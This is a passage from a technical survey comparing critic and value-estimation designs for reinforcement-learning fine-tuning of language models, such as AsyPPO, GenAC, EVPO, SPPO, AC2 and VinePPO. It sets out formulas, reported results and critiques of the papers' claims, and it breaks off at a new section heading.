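*Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, ICLR 2026) introduces AsyPPO, which keeps a separate token-level critic but makes it smaller. The policies and critics are all open models from the Qwen3 family.

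A single small critic can help train a larger policy, but results suffer if it is too small. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with a 0.6-billion-parameter critic improved clearly on its starting score but did worse than with a full-size critic. A 1.7-billion-parameter critic could guide the 8-billion-parameter policy but not a 14-billion-parameter one, which needed a 4-billion-parameter critic.

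AsyPPO uses two small critics and averages their predictions. If the critics' errors at a prefix are $e_1$ and $e_2$, the squared error of the average is

$$\left(\frac{e_1 + e_2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{e_1^2 + e_2^2}{2} - \frac{(e_1 - e_2)^2}{4}$$

Suppose the true value is 0.5 and two critics predict 0.3 and 0.6. Their squared errors average 0.025, while their average prediction, 0.45, has a squared error of 0.0025. Averaging helps to the extent that the critics disagree. Liu and colleagues found that two critics that started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same data made nearly identical predictions, so averaging them helped little.

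To address this, they train the two critics on different responses to each prompt. The abstract describes "disjoint prompt shards", but the method divides each prompt's responses equally between the critics. In the preprint of the same paper, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) list 32 responses per prompt, so each critic trains on 16. Splitting by prompt instead would let each critic overfit to the kinds of problem it had seen. The method needs many responses per prompt, so it doesn't suit single-rollout training.

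The split made the critics' predictions differ more, and the policy improved. But more disagreement doesn't guarantee a more accurate average, because each critic trains on half the data and may be worse on its own. Liu and colleagues do not measure the critics' error against sampled continuations, but their ablations are consistent with a trade-off between disagreement and the accuracy of each critic. Two critics did clearly better than one, but four or eight brought no comparable gain. With eight, each critic would train on only four responses per prompt.

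AsyPPO also uses the disagreement, measured as the standard deviation of the two predictions, to change the policy's objective in two ways:

- **Advantage masking.** The 20% of prefixes where the critics agree most contribute nothing to the policy update. Liu and colleagues argue that agreement marks common, predictable prefixes from which the policy has little left to learn.
- **Entropy filtering.** Many recipes add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the choice of next token uncertain, so that the policy continues to explore. AsyPPO drops this bonus at the 20% of prefixes where the critics disagree most, on the grounds that these are often noise unrelated to the reasoning.

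Masking added about 6 points when the policy took four update steps on each batch, and entropy filtering scored about 7 points higher than a plain entropy bonus. Masking 5% of prefixes by agreement worked better than masking the 5% with the lowest entropy.

The explanation for masking is doubtful, though, because critics can agree and both be wrong. In the running example, two flat critics might both predict 0.7 before the sign error, and AsyPPO would then discard the credit for the one token that decided the outcome. As evidence for their explanation, Liu and colleagues show that prefixes with high disagreement tend to produce larger policy gradients, but noise also makes gradients larger. The first rule also treats disagreement as a sign of useful information, while the second treats it as a sign of irrelevance. Masking is at least fairly safe, because disagreement depends only on the prefix,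 so the mask decides which prefixes count without favouring one next token over another.

All the policies trained on 5,000 mathematics questions. AsyPPO reportedly outperformed PPO with a full-size critic by more than 6% for the 4-billion-parameter policy and by about 3% for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter policies. With two 4-billion-parameter critics, the 14-billion-parameter policy scored about 3 points higher on four benchmarks than it did with GRPO. That run also used masking and filtering, so the critics alone may not explain the difference. The preprint's settings use a single random seed.

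Liu and colleagues report 20% lower peak memory than PPO with a full-size critic, and training steps about 20 seconds shorter. The steps took roughly 800 seconds, so this saves only about 2.5% of the time.

### The argument that bigger scalar critics don't help

In one of AsyPPO's ablations, the 8-billion-parameter policy's best score rose steadily as the two critics grew from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. *Bringing Value Models Back* reaches a different conclusion about scalar critics, based on theory and experiment.

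The theoretical argument for critics that reason is that a scalar critic does a fixed amount of sequential computation, one pass through its layers, however hard the question. Under standard assumptions, a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of computations that finish in a constant number of parallel steps. Theorists have constructed decision problems whose optimal values are as hard to compute as anything solvable in polynomial time, and most researchers believe such problems lie outside TC⁰. A larger critic would still be limited to TC⁰, but a model that writes out intermediate steps can do more sequential work and solve problems outside it.

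The theorem shows that a critic that doesn't reason cannot compute some value functions, but it doesn't show that the values of ordinary mathematics responses are among them. A critic only needs to approximate values well on the prefixes its policy writes. The theorem also concerns optimal values, whereas a critic predicts the results of the current policy. Avoiding the limit requires reasoning whose length grows with the problem, but GenAC's critic stops at 1,024 tokens. *Bringing Value Models Back* acknowledges this gap.

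In one experiment, scalar critics with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters were trained to predict the rewards of a frozen policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, with ten random seeds per size. The test set had 14,190 prefixes, each with a value estimated from 16 continuations. The scalar critics had similar final errors at every size, and their errors varied widely between seeds. Critics that reasoned in text had lower errors at every size, and these errors fell as the critics got larger and varied much less.

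The variation between seeds partly undermines the theory. If scalar critics were limited only by what they can represent, all seeds should reach the same minimum error, so the wide spread suggests that optimization is also a problem. Each scalar critic trained for only 100 or 200 steps, which may be too few for the larger ones to show an advantage. The conflict with AsyPPO may also be smaller than it looks, because one experiment measured value error under a frozen policy and the other measured the final score of a changing policy, with a single seed listed.

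### GenAC, a critic that writes before it predicts

GenAC (generative actor-critic) keeps the critic's language-model output layer. The critic reads the problem and the partial response, writes about 300 tokens of analysis, and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which GenAC divides by 10 to get the value. Doing this at every token would take far too much compute, so GenAC splits each response at full stops and line breaks into segments that average about 120 tokens, and all tokens in a segment share one value. The value at the start of a response comes from the average reward of the eight responses to the prompt.

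Training has three stages:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** GPT-5 writes example analyses for partial responses, and the critic learns to imitate them. This mainly keeps the length of its reasoning stable.
2. **Reinforcement learning with a frozen policy.** The critic predicts a value $\hat{v}$ and earns the reward $1 - (R - \hat{v})^2$, or 0 if its output contains no readable score.
3. **Joint training.** The critic continues to learn from the same reward while the policy trains with PPO.

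The reward in the second stage is one minus the squared error, so reinforcement learning on text has the same target as squared-error regression on the observed reward.

The critic's prompt also describes the policy. It gives the policy's size and a running average of its recent rewards, such as 0.29, and asks the critic to judge the policy's ability from the partial solution. The table shows the mean squared error after each stage, with and without this information:

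| Critic | With policy information | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no training | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, no training | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.051 | 0.058 |

GPT-5 is a much stronger model than the trained critic but predicted far less accurately, because it lacks information about how often this particular policy recovers from a mistake. Adding information about the policy helped at every stage, though much less than training did. A running average can correct the part of critic lag that comes from the policy's overall improvement, but it doesn't show which approaches the policy has learned to complete, and that part of the lag was more harmful.

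In a direct comparison on the training distribution, the reasoning critic's squared error was 0.053 and the scalar critic's 0.067. Noise from the 16 continuations accounts for up to 0.016 of each. The gap was wider on other problems, at 0.025 against 0.052 on AIME 2024 and 0.030 against 0.058 on science questions. A second test asked each critic to pick the best of several candidate next segments:

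| Candidates | Random choice | Scalar critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

This test compares alternatives, so it is closer than average error to what token credit requires. The reasoning critic was clearly better, but with eight candidates it still missed the best one two times out of three. Some of these misses come from noise in the reference, which used 32 continuations per candidate.

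The gain for the policy was smaller. After 200 steps with Qwen3-8B-Base, GenAC averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks in a single run. VC-PPO, which uses a pretrained scalar critic, averaged 50.9% over three runs, the best of which reached 51.2%. GRPO averaged 50.0% over three runs, and RLOO scored 49.9% in one run. Nearly all of GenAC's lead over VC-PPO came from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Its 3.8-point lead on AIME 2024 amounts to about one of the 30 problems. GenAC was level with VC-PPO or slightly behind it on three of the other four benchmarks.

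Generating the critic's analysis adds the most computation. The critic writes 300 tokens of analysis for every 120 tokens of response, or 2.5 times as many as the policy. By the paper's count, a training step takes 2.1 times the computation of PPO and 3.8 times that of GRPO. The count includes generated tokens at the same weight as tokens the model only reads, but generation is usually slower, so training time could increase by more. Requesting ten values per long response instead of 33 would reduce the calculated computation to 2.4 times GRPO's, but no training run has measured how much of the gain would remain.

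*Trust the Critic More* adopts the same kind of critic for its method, AC2, which relies on the critic's predictions much more heavily.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Critic parameters trained | Extra tokens generated | Measured value accuracy | Gain in final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size scalar critic (VC-PPO) | As many as the policy | None | Squared error 0.067 per prefix | 0.9 points over GRPO |
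| AsyPPO | 8 billion for a 14-billion policy | None | Not measured | About 3 points over GRPO |
| POISE | About 15,000 | None | Absolute error 0.12 to 0.23 per prompt | 1.4 and 2.0 points over DAPO |
| GenAC | As many as the policy | 2.5 per response token | Squared error 0.053 per prefix | 1.9 points over GRPO |

Only the first and last rows come from the same experiment. POISE's accuracy figure is an absolute error for whole prompts, measured against eight responses, while GenAC's is a squared error for partial responses, measured against 16 continuations. A critic could do well on POISE's test without being able to predict changes within a response.

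The gains aren't comparable either, since the studies used different policies, training problems and benchmarks. They also sampled different numbers of responses per prompt, with 32 in AsyPPO, eight in GenAC and two in POISE. AsyPPO's advantage over GRPO might shrink if GRPO used a group size that suited it better, and POISE's advantage over DAPO comes partly from its wider range of prompts.

These gains don't show that a critic can locate the decisive step in a response. POISE gives every token the same credit. GenAC and the listed AsyPPO settings use $\lambda = 1$, so before normalization every segment of a failed response gets zero or negative credit, including the correct steps before the mistake. GenAC's critic may be accurate enough to give those steps positive credit, but they could get it only with a lower $\lambda$.

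## How far the policy update should rely on the critic

GenAC's critic could compare individual steps fairly well, but GenAC used the critic's predictions only as a baseline in the policy update. Some other recipes don't use the critic, some mix its predictions with the observed reward, and some use them in place of the reward.

| Use of the critic | Credit for a token | Effect of critic errors | Examples |
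|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reward minus the group mean | None | GRPO, RLOO |
| Baseline only ($\lambda = 1$) | Reward minus the critic's prediction | More noise | SPPO, GenAC |
| Mixed with the reward | GAE with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 | Noise and bias | VC-PPO, SAO |
| In place of the reward | A predicted value, usually minus a baseline | Bias that more samples don't remove | DVPO, AC2 |

A recipe can also change how much it relies on the critic during training. EVPO switches between the group mean and a critic baseline, and AC2 switches between observed rewards and the critic's predictions.

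### Switching the baseline with explained variance

In EVPO (explained variance policy optimization), Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep $\lambda$ at 1, so the critic can only add or remove noise. For each prompt, EVPO samples a group of responses and computes the critic's explained variance against their rewards. If the explained variance is positive, each token's credit is the reward minus the critic's prediction. Otherwise, the credit is the reward minus the group's mean reward. The critic keeps training in both cases.

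The rule follows from comparing the errors of the two baselines. The reward equals the true value of the prefix plus noise from the tokens the policy has yet to sample. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of that noise, $P_C$ the variance of the critic's error, and $P_M$ the variance of the true values around their mean, which measures how badly the group mean predicts them. If the critic's errors are unrelated to the sampling noise, the rewards have variance $P_M + \sigma^2$, and the rewards minus the predictions have variance $P_C + \sigma^2$. Therefore

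$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{P_C + \sigma^2}{P_M + \sigma^2} = \frac{P_M - P_C}{P_M + \sigma^2}$$

The denominator is positive, so explained variance is positive exactly when the critic's error variance is smaller than the group mean's.

Suppose a prompt has a value of 0.5 and the policy's next step moves the value to 0.7 or 0.3 with equal probability. At the later prefixes, $P_M$ is 0.04 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.21. Credits computed with the group mean have a variance of 0.25.

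| Standard deviation of the critic's error | Explained variance | Variance of the credit with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | −0.20 | 0.30 |

Even a perfect critic reaches only 0.16 here, because it can remove at most 16% of the variance.

Pan and colleagues also derive the best mixture of the two baselines with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements. The critic's prediction gets the weight $P_M/(P_M + P_C)$. They use a hard switch instead because they consider this weight impossible to compute without the true values. But the formula already assumes that the critic's errors are unrelated to the true values, and under that assumption the weight equals the slope of a regression of rewards on predictions. The weight can therefore be estimated from a batch, though an estimate from a small group would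 be noisy.

The switch has the same problem with small groups. Pan and colleagues prove that EVPO's credit is never noisier than credit from the better of the two baselines, but the proof uses exact variances, and they acknowledge having no bounds for variances estimated from a finite batch.

The rule also ignores constant errors, because they don't affect explained variance. If the predictions of the critic with an error of 0.1 in the table were also 0.3 too high at every prefix, its explained variance would still be 0.12 and EVPO would use it. But the mean squared credit, which determines the noise in the policy gradient, would rise from 0.22 to 0.22 + 0.3² = 0.31, which is higher than the 0.25 for the group mean.

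The EVPO experiments used Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target), FrozenLake, a simulated web shop and competition mathematics. The policy had 7 billion parameters for mathematics and 3 billion for the other tasks. StarPO-S is a version of PPO that filters out groups whose rewards barely vary.

| Success rate (%) | Untrained | PPO | StarPO-S | GRPO | DAPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
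| Sokoban | 13.9 | 31.4 | 45.5 | 15.6 | 16.2 | 60.4 |
| FrozenLake | 13.3 | 61.1 | 35.9 | 23.4 | 20.7 | 68.4 |
| Web shop | 2.5 | 25.2 | 17.8 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 30.3 |
| Mathematics | 33.2 | 37.3 | 37.1 | 37.9 | 38.5 | 41.6 |

Each score is the best checkpoint's result on 32 test prompts with 16 attempts each. On mathematics, EVPO leads DAPO by 3.1 points, which is about the size of the sampling error in the difference between two such scores. The Sokoban gain is far too large for sampling error to explain.

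Much of the Sokoban gain may come from protecting the policy from an inaccurate critic early in training. PPO's explained variance on Sokoban stayed low for about 150 steps, while its policy gradients were unusually large. Pan and colleagues tried two simpler remedies. One replaced the critic with the mean reward for the first 50 steps on Sokoban and 25 on FrozenLake, and the other trained the critic alone for 200 steps. Both made PPO learn faster and more steadily. The main comparison uses PPO without either remedy, so it doesn't show how much the continuing switch adds beyond them.

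They also support the zero threshold with two experiments. In the first, they added random noise to a trained critic's predictions, and performance fell as the noise grew, collapsing completely at a standard deviation of 10. With rewards between −0.1 and 1, noise of that size pushes explained variance below −300, so the collapse is weak evidence about what happens near zero. The second experiment, which is more relevant, compared thresholds of −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and zero gave the best results. A positive threshold led to collapse late in training, and a negative one slowed learning early on. The example suggests that a threshold of 0.2 could fail because it would reject even a perfect critic where later tokens add a lot of noise.

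### One credit for the whole response

*SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids token-level credit by treating the prompt as the only state and the whole response as one action. Its critic reads the prompt and predicts the policy's probability of success, and it learns from right-or-wrong outcomes with a cross-entropy loss. Every token in the response then gets the same credit, $R - V(s_0)$, as in GRPO, but SPPO needs only one response per prompt.

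One paper rejects token-level credit because of what it calls the tail effect. It plots a standard PPO critic's predictions for right and wrong responses to the same problems, and the curves overlap until the last few tokens. It objects that credit vanishes near the end of a correct response and that mistakes in the middle of a wrong one go unpunished.

Neither observation shows that token-level credit is harmful. Once a response has settled on the right answer, its remaining tokens can hardly change the outcome and should get little credit. In the middle of a response, a critic whose predictions barely move from the prompt's value gives nearly the same credit as SPPO. The plots therefore show a critic that adds little to a prompt-level baseline. A single right-or-wrong reward also has the same maximum variance at any response length, whereas Wang and colleagues claim that the variance of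 PPO's credit grows in proportion to length.

PPO nevertheless did worse in their experiments, which trained two DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models on mathematics. The scores are averages over five benchmarks:

| Method | 1.5-billion policy | 7-billion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0 | 52.5 |
| PPO, token-level critic | 44.1 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, eight responses per prompt | 47.1 | 57.4 |
| SPPO | 48.1 | 58.1 |
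| SPPO, 1.5-billion critic | – | 58.6 |

SPPO's lead over GRPO is weak evidence. For the larger policy, SPPO scored higher on AIME 2024 but was level or slightly behind on the other four benchmarks, and the AIME gap of 3.75 points is about one problem out of 30. SPPO's lead over PPO is larger, and a control run suggests that the loss function doesn't explain it. In that run, Wang and colleagues trained a token-level critic with SPPO's cross-entropy loss, but the policy's scores still fell, so they stopped at 500 steps.

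SPPO reportedly matched GRPO's best score 5.9 times faster. If both methods used the same number of prompts per step, GRPO generated eight times as much text for each update. A GRPO run with fewer prompts per step would show how much of the speedup comes from the critic. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter critic with a smaller one reduced memory use by 12.8%.

The critic's prompt-level predictions were tested on 200 prompts, with 64 responses sampled for each. The predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with the policy's success rate, but they clustered around 0.6 to 0.7, whereas the policy solved most prompts either almost always or almost never. The critic predicted about 0.5 for prompts that the policy almost never solved. Almost every response to such a prompt fails and gets a credit of about −0.5, which is noise. Using the group mean as the baseline would give these responses a credit of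 about zero.

### One credit per turn

An agent's episode divides naturally into turns, because each response the model writes triggers one action in the environment. *Turn-PPO* (2025) computes credit from the change in predicted value between one turn and the next, and clips the probability ratio of the whole turn. This takes as much computation as token-level PPO, because the critic and the policy still process every token.

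*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (Luo, Mao et al., 2026) uses one credit per turn but clips each token's probability ratio separately. Its agents save notes to files and read them back after the context window is cleared. The credit for a turn is the sum of the remaining rewards in the episode minus the critic's prediction at the start of the turn ($\lambda = 1$). The critic still trains on every token, so it doesn't lose training signal the way the last-token variant in the SAO experiments did.

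Luo and colleagues justify turn-level credit by arguing that splitting a reward across tokens depends on a learned value function, which makes the credit noisy. At $\lambda = 1$, though, both turn-level and token-level credit keep the observed reward in full. They differ only in the baseline. Turn-level credit subtracts the critic's prediction at the start of the turn, while token-level credit subtracts its prediction just before each token. Token-level credit is therefore noisier only if the critic's predictions get worse as the turn goes on, for example because it predicts poorly from half-written commands.

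The 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 54.4% of 512 test tasks, drawn equally from shopping, coding, web research and machine learning. An agent that learned to summarize its context instead succeeded on 48.0%. The two agents use different memory systems, so this comparison isn't evidence about the unit of credit. The 95% interval for the 6.4-point difference runs from 3.3 to 9.5 points, and it doesn't include variation between training runs. Small differences between credit units would therefore be hard to detect with a test of this size.

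*VETTA* (2026) combines both units, using a critic with one output for turns and another for tokens. The method subtracts the response's mean token credit from each token's credit, then combines the result with the turn's credit. In the running example, the turn's credit is −0.5 and the token credits are +0.2, −0.6 and −0.1. If the two are added after the subtraction, the sound opening gets about −0.13, the sign error −0.93 and the final token −0.43. The average remains −0.5, so the token-level predictions only redistribute the turn's credit.

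### Scoring unfinished responses

AC2 (actor-critic with action chunking), the method in *Trust the Critic More*, uses the critic to avoid finishing most responses. It assigns credit to chunks of 10,000 tokens, in responses that may run to 50,000. Each training step has five parts:

1. Write one full response to each of 192 problems and add them to a replay buffer, which holds the latest 256 responses, right or wrong. The policy doesn't train on these responses directly.
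2. Take 192 responses from the buffer and cut each at a random multiple of 10,000 tokens. The text before the cut is the prefix, and it may be empty.
3. Sample 16 continuations of each prefix. If the critic is reliable on that problem, stop each continuation after 10,000 tokens and use the critic's prediction at that point as its value. Otherwise, finish the responses and use their rewards.
4. Subtract the mean of the 16 values from each one. Every new token in a continuation gets the resulting credit, while the replayed prefix gets none.
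5. Train the critic to predict the group's mean value at the prefix.

Suppose four continuations of a prefix end at points from which the policy succeeds with probability 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. An exact critic would predict these values, and subtracting their mean gives credits of +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. If the policy instead finished each response once and the credits came from the outcomes, the most promising continuation would fail 20% of the time and then get a credit of zero or less. Using the critic's predictions avoids this noise and the compute needed to generate the rest of each response.

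AC2 uses the same network as critic and policy. Like GenAC's critic, AC2's critic predicts through the language model's ordinary output, but it writes no analysis first. Its prompt contains the problem and the partial response, and it outputs one of eleven values from 0 to 1. If the policy has already solved the problem with a score of at least six out of seven points, the prompt also includes one such solution as a reference. The critic trains on prompts with and without this reference.

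AC2 decides separately for each problem whether to rely on the critic. It measures the critic's error as the gap between its prediction at a prefix and the mean value of the 16 continuations, which are finished responses until the problem is ready. A problem is ready when three conditions hold:

- The average error over all prefixes in the last five steps is below 0.20.
- The error last recorded for this problem is below 0.18.
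- The policy has solved the problem at least once.

AC2 still finishes the responses for a quarter of the ready problems so that real rewards keep correcting the critic. The share of sampled problems that were ready rose to about 70% by step 200.

The readiness test doesn't measure how well the critic ranks the endpoints of the 16 continuations, which is what matters for credit. Suppose a prefix is worth 0.5 and the critic predicts 0.5 there and at the end of every continuation. The measured error is zero, so the problem passes, but all 16 continuations get zero credit. Such a critic doesn't mislead the policy, but the policy learns nothing from that problem except when AC2 finishes the responses.

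### AC2's results and ablations

The experiments compared AC2 with GRPO by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model on about 5,200 olympiad proof problems and testing it on the 60 problems in IMO-ProofBench. A language model graded each proof out of seven points. AC2 reached a peak score of 20.57%, against 18.50% for GRPO with the best of three learning rates. When only the best of 16 attempts at each problem counted, the two methods levelled off at about the same score, so AC2 raised the average quality of the proofs more than it extended what the model could prove.

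AC2 passed GRPO's peak after 90 steps, while GRPO took 120 steps to reach it. By those points, GRPO had used 2.5 times as much computation to generate responses. The difference in steps accounts for a factor of 1.3, and the remaining factor of about 1.9 comes from AC2 generating less text per step. This comparison leaves out the critic's predictions, the grading and the parameter updates. *Trust the Critic More* also fits GPU hours to generation computation for the AC2 run, with a fixed amount of about six GPU hours per step. If the same relationship held for GRPO, it would have used about 2.3 times as many GPU hours as AC2.

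A version of GRPO that also starts from replayed prefixes, but finishes every response, fell well behind AC2 for the same writing computation. Replay alone therefore doesn't explain the gain. The other variants changed one or more parts of AC2:

| Variant | Result |
|---|---|
| Never finish responses for ready problems | Peak of 18.66%, slightly less stable |
| One continuation per prefix, with the critic's own prediction as the baseline | Similar to full AC2 |
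| Refill the buffer only every ten steps | Levelled off at 17.90% |
| Replay only correct responses | 17.35% at step 60, then 14.67% at step 110 |
| 2,000-token chunks | Peak of 16.62% at step 100, then 13.57% at step 120 |
| Treat every problem as ready | 13.10% at step 40, against 15.33% with the per-problem test |

The last two rows matter most for how far to trust a critic. When AC2 treated every problem as ready, the policy's score fell between steps 30 and 40. At step 40, the per-problem test would have accepted only 18% of the problems. Both runs used one continuation per prefix. The run without the test lasted only 20 steps after branching from the main run, so it shows early harm but not whether the critic would have recovered.

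The 2,000-token run performed about as well as the main run until step 50 (16.03% against 16.41%) and then stopped improving. Shorter chunks also changed where AC2 could cut the prefixes, so chunk length may not be the only cause. None of the variants removes the reference solution from a full training run. The evidence for including it is that the critic's error was lower with the solution in its prompt at all four checkpoints tested. A reference could also make the critic underrate a valid proof that uses a different approach.

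In direct checks, the critic was useful but far from exact. At step 80, its predictions at 256 prefixes of ready problems were wrong by 0.21 on average, above the 0.18 limit each problem had met to count as ready. The check cut responses at different points than training did, and a problem can qualify through a single error measurement that is low by chance. The average of the 16 endpoint values in a group was much closer to the average reward, with an error of 0.065. However, about a third of the groups contained only finished responses, where the error is zero by construction. In groups that relied entirely on the critic, the error was 0.11.

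AC2's largest practical restriction is that it must revisit the same problems, both to measure the critic's error and to collect reference solutions, so it doesn't suit training runs that use each problem once.

### Token, chunk or response

As long as the credit includes the full observed reward, the choice of credit unit only changes the baseline, and a more accurate baseline gives less noise. SPPO beat a standard token-level critic, but TPPO's modified token-level critic clearly beat SPPO. SPPO's success is therefore stronger evidence against the standard critic than against token-level credit.

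The choice matters more when predictions replace the reward, because the critic must then detect how much the value changed over one unit. For an exact value function, the squared changes along a response add up, on average, to the variance of the reward, whatever the size of the units. Take a response of 50,000 tokens to a problem that the policy solves half the time, so that this variance is 0.25, and suppose the changes are spread evenly:

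| Unit of credit | Typical change in value per unit |
|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.5 |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.22 |
| 2,000 tokens | 0.10 |
| One token | 0.002 |

With a critic error of about 0.1, the change in value over 10,000 tokens is about twice the error, and the change over 2,000 tokens is no larger than the error. The change at a single token is about 45 times smaller than the change over 2,000 tokens. This fits AC2's results with the two chunk lengths. The comparison probably overstates the problem for single tokens, because neighbouring prefixes share most of the critic's error and the shared part cancels in the difference. Real changes are also uneven. A critic with an error of 0.1 could detect a sign error that lowers the value by 0.6, if it can recognize the mistake.

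Larger units also make credit less precise. A 10,000-token chunk may contain both a useful lemma and the mistake that ruins the proof, and AC2 gives both the same credit. Only averaging over many chunks can separate their effects, just as GRPO has to average over many responses because it gives every token in a response the same credit. In the SAO experiments, which mixed predictions with the observed reward, token-level credit did better than either turn-level version, although SAO trained its critic more thoroughly than most recipes do.

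## Estimating values without a trained critic

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) estimates the value of a prefix by having the policy complete it several times. This requires generating extra text but no critic, whereas AC2 generates less text by using a critic's prediction in place of the rest of a response. The idea behind VinePPO first appeared in 2024, and several later methods try to reduce the computation it needs.

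### How VinePPO assigns credit

A robot usually can't return to an arbitrary earlier moment, but a language model can restart from any point in a response by rereading the text up to that point. VinePPO uses this in five steps:

1. The policy writes a response, and a simple rule splits it into reasoning steps. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, each line is a step. In MATH, a set of competition problems, the rule splits at line breaks and punctuation outside formulas, and tries to divide any step longer than 100 characters.
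2. At the start of every step, the policy writes $K$ new continuations (nine by default), and the verifier scores each one.
3. The average of the $K$ rewards is the value estimate for that prefix.
4. Every token in a step gets the estimate after the step minus the estimate before it. After the last step, the observed reward takes the place of the estimate.
5. PPO updates the policy on the original response, and VinePPO discards the continuations.

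This credit is correct on average for any $K$, even 1, because the continuations after a step are fresh samples from the policy and the estimate before the step doesn't depend on the step's tokens. $K$ affects only the noise. In the running example, the sound opening raises the value from 0.5 to 0.7, and its credit has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(0.25 + 0.21)/K}$. That is 0.68 with one continuation and 0.23 with nine, compared with 0.46 for group credit. In tests on a 1.1-billion-parameter model with $K$ at 1, 3 and 9, accuracy rose with $K$, and the runs with more continuations converged in less time.

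Neighbouring steps share a value estimate, so an error in it raises one step's credit and lowers the other's. In one published example, a policy adds two fractions, and two consecutive steps get −0.3 and +0.4, though Kazemnejad and colleagues describe them as neither meaningfully wrong nor insightful. With nine continuations per estimate, the standard error of a change in value can reach 0.24, so sampling noise could easily produce this pattern. The credit is clearly informative in another example, where the problem gives a formula for $g(f(x))$ and asks for $g(4)$. The step that sets $x = 4$ instead of $f(x) = 4$ gets −0.6.

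### The test of PPO's critic

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the value estimates of PPO's critic and VinePPO on MATH with DeepSeekMath 7B, using 256 continuations per prefix as the reference. PPO's critic scored well on the usual measure, with an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9 across their tasks. But when the policy wrote five candidate next steps from the same prefix, the critic picked the best one at close to the chance rate of 20% for most of training. VinePPO's estimates picked it far more often. The critic also got worse towards the end of a response. They suggest this is because early steps resemble the training data, which the critic can memorize, while later steps are more varied.

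The ranking test is hard because most steps barely change the chance of success, so the candidates are often nearly tied. Near-ties alone can't explain the critic's result, since the sampled estimates were tested on the same candidates. The scalar critic in the GenAC experiments clearly beat chance on a similar test, but the critic that Chen and colleagues trained was less accurate than an estimate from two sampled continuations.

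Another test, which counts an estimate as correct if it falls within 0.05 of the reference, is less informative than it looks. By this measure, the critic improved to 65% during training, and VinePPO scored between 70% and 90%. VinePPO's estimate is an average of nine right-or-wrong rewards, so it is always a multiple of 1/9. The multiples closest to 0.5 are 0.444 and 0.556, so VinePPO can never be correct at a prefix with a value of exactly 0.5. Its high score must come mostly from prefixes where the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails.

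### Training results

VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on MATH and GSM8K with both DeepSeekMath 7B and the 1.1-billion-parameter RhoMath. The gap was wider on MATH, the harder dataset. VinePPO also generalized better, reaching higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy. At a sampling temperature of 1, which makes responses more varied, VinePPO kept improving while PPO diverged.

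PPO and VinePPO differ in more than their value estimates, although Kazemnejad and colleagues say that this is the only difference and that comparing the two therefore isolates the effect of credit assignment. Their hyperparameter search chose $\lambda = 1$ for PPO, which makes the critic only a baseline, so its poor ranking of next steps could not bias the policy's updates. VinePPO's credit is the difference between two successive values, as at $\lambda = 0$, so it also removes the noise from everything written after the step. A run that used the sampled values only as baselines would show how much of the gain comes from better values and how much from removing this noise.

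VinePPO removes the critic, which takes 112 GB of GPU memory for a 7-billion-parameter model when the optimizer is included. In exchange, each training step takes longer:

| Model | PPO, seconds per step | VinePPO, seconds per step | Fewer steps to reach PPO's best accuracy | Reported time saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9 times | 3.0 times |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8 times | 1.51 times |

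The figures for the larger model are consistent, since taking 2.8 times fewer steps that each last 1.87 times as long gives a 1.5-fold speedup. For the smaller model, the average step times imply a speedup of about 1.9, not 3.0. All methods trained on 64 responses per problem, but that number excludes VinePPO's continuations. The experiments therefore don't show how GRPO would perform if it generated as much text as VinePPO.

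### The cost of continuation sampling

Suppose a response has $n$ steps of equal length and VinePPO samples $K$ continuations from the start of each. A continuation from the first step is as long as the whole response, one from the second is $(n-1)/n$ of that length, and one from the last is $1/n$. Measured in response lengths, the extra text is

$$K\left(\frac{n}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right) = \frac{K(n+1)}{2}$$

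If steps keep the same size, a response ten times as long has ten times as many of them, and each continuation is about ten times as long. The total text therefore grows roughly with the square of the response's length. The table uses $K = 9$ and the highest generation speed reported for VinePPO, 30,000 tokens per second for the 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 processors:

| Response length | Steps | Extra text, in response lengths | Extra tokens per response | Time for a batch of 512 responses |
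|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 10 | 49.5 | 49,500 | 14 minutes |
| 10,000 tokens | 100 | 454.5 | 4.5 million | 21.5 hours |

Fast inference offsets part of this extra computation. The software can process a shared prefix once, generate many continuations in parallel, and skip the gradient computation that training needs. VinePPO's steps therefore took two to five times as long as PPO's, rather than fifty times. These savings reduce the compute per token, but the amount of generated text still grows with the square of the response length. VinePPO's experiments limited responses to 1,024 tokens, whereas reasoning models often write more than 10,000.

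### Sampling at fewer points

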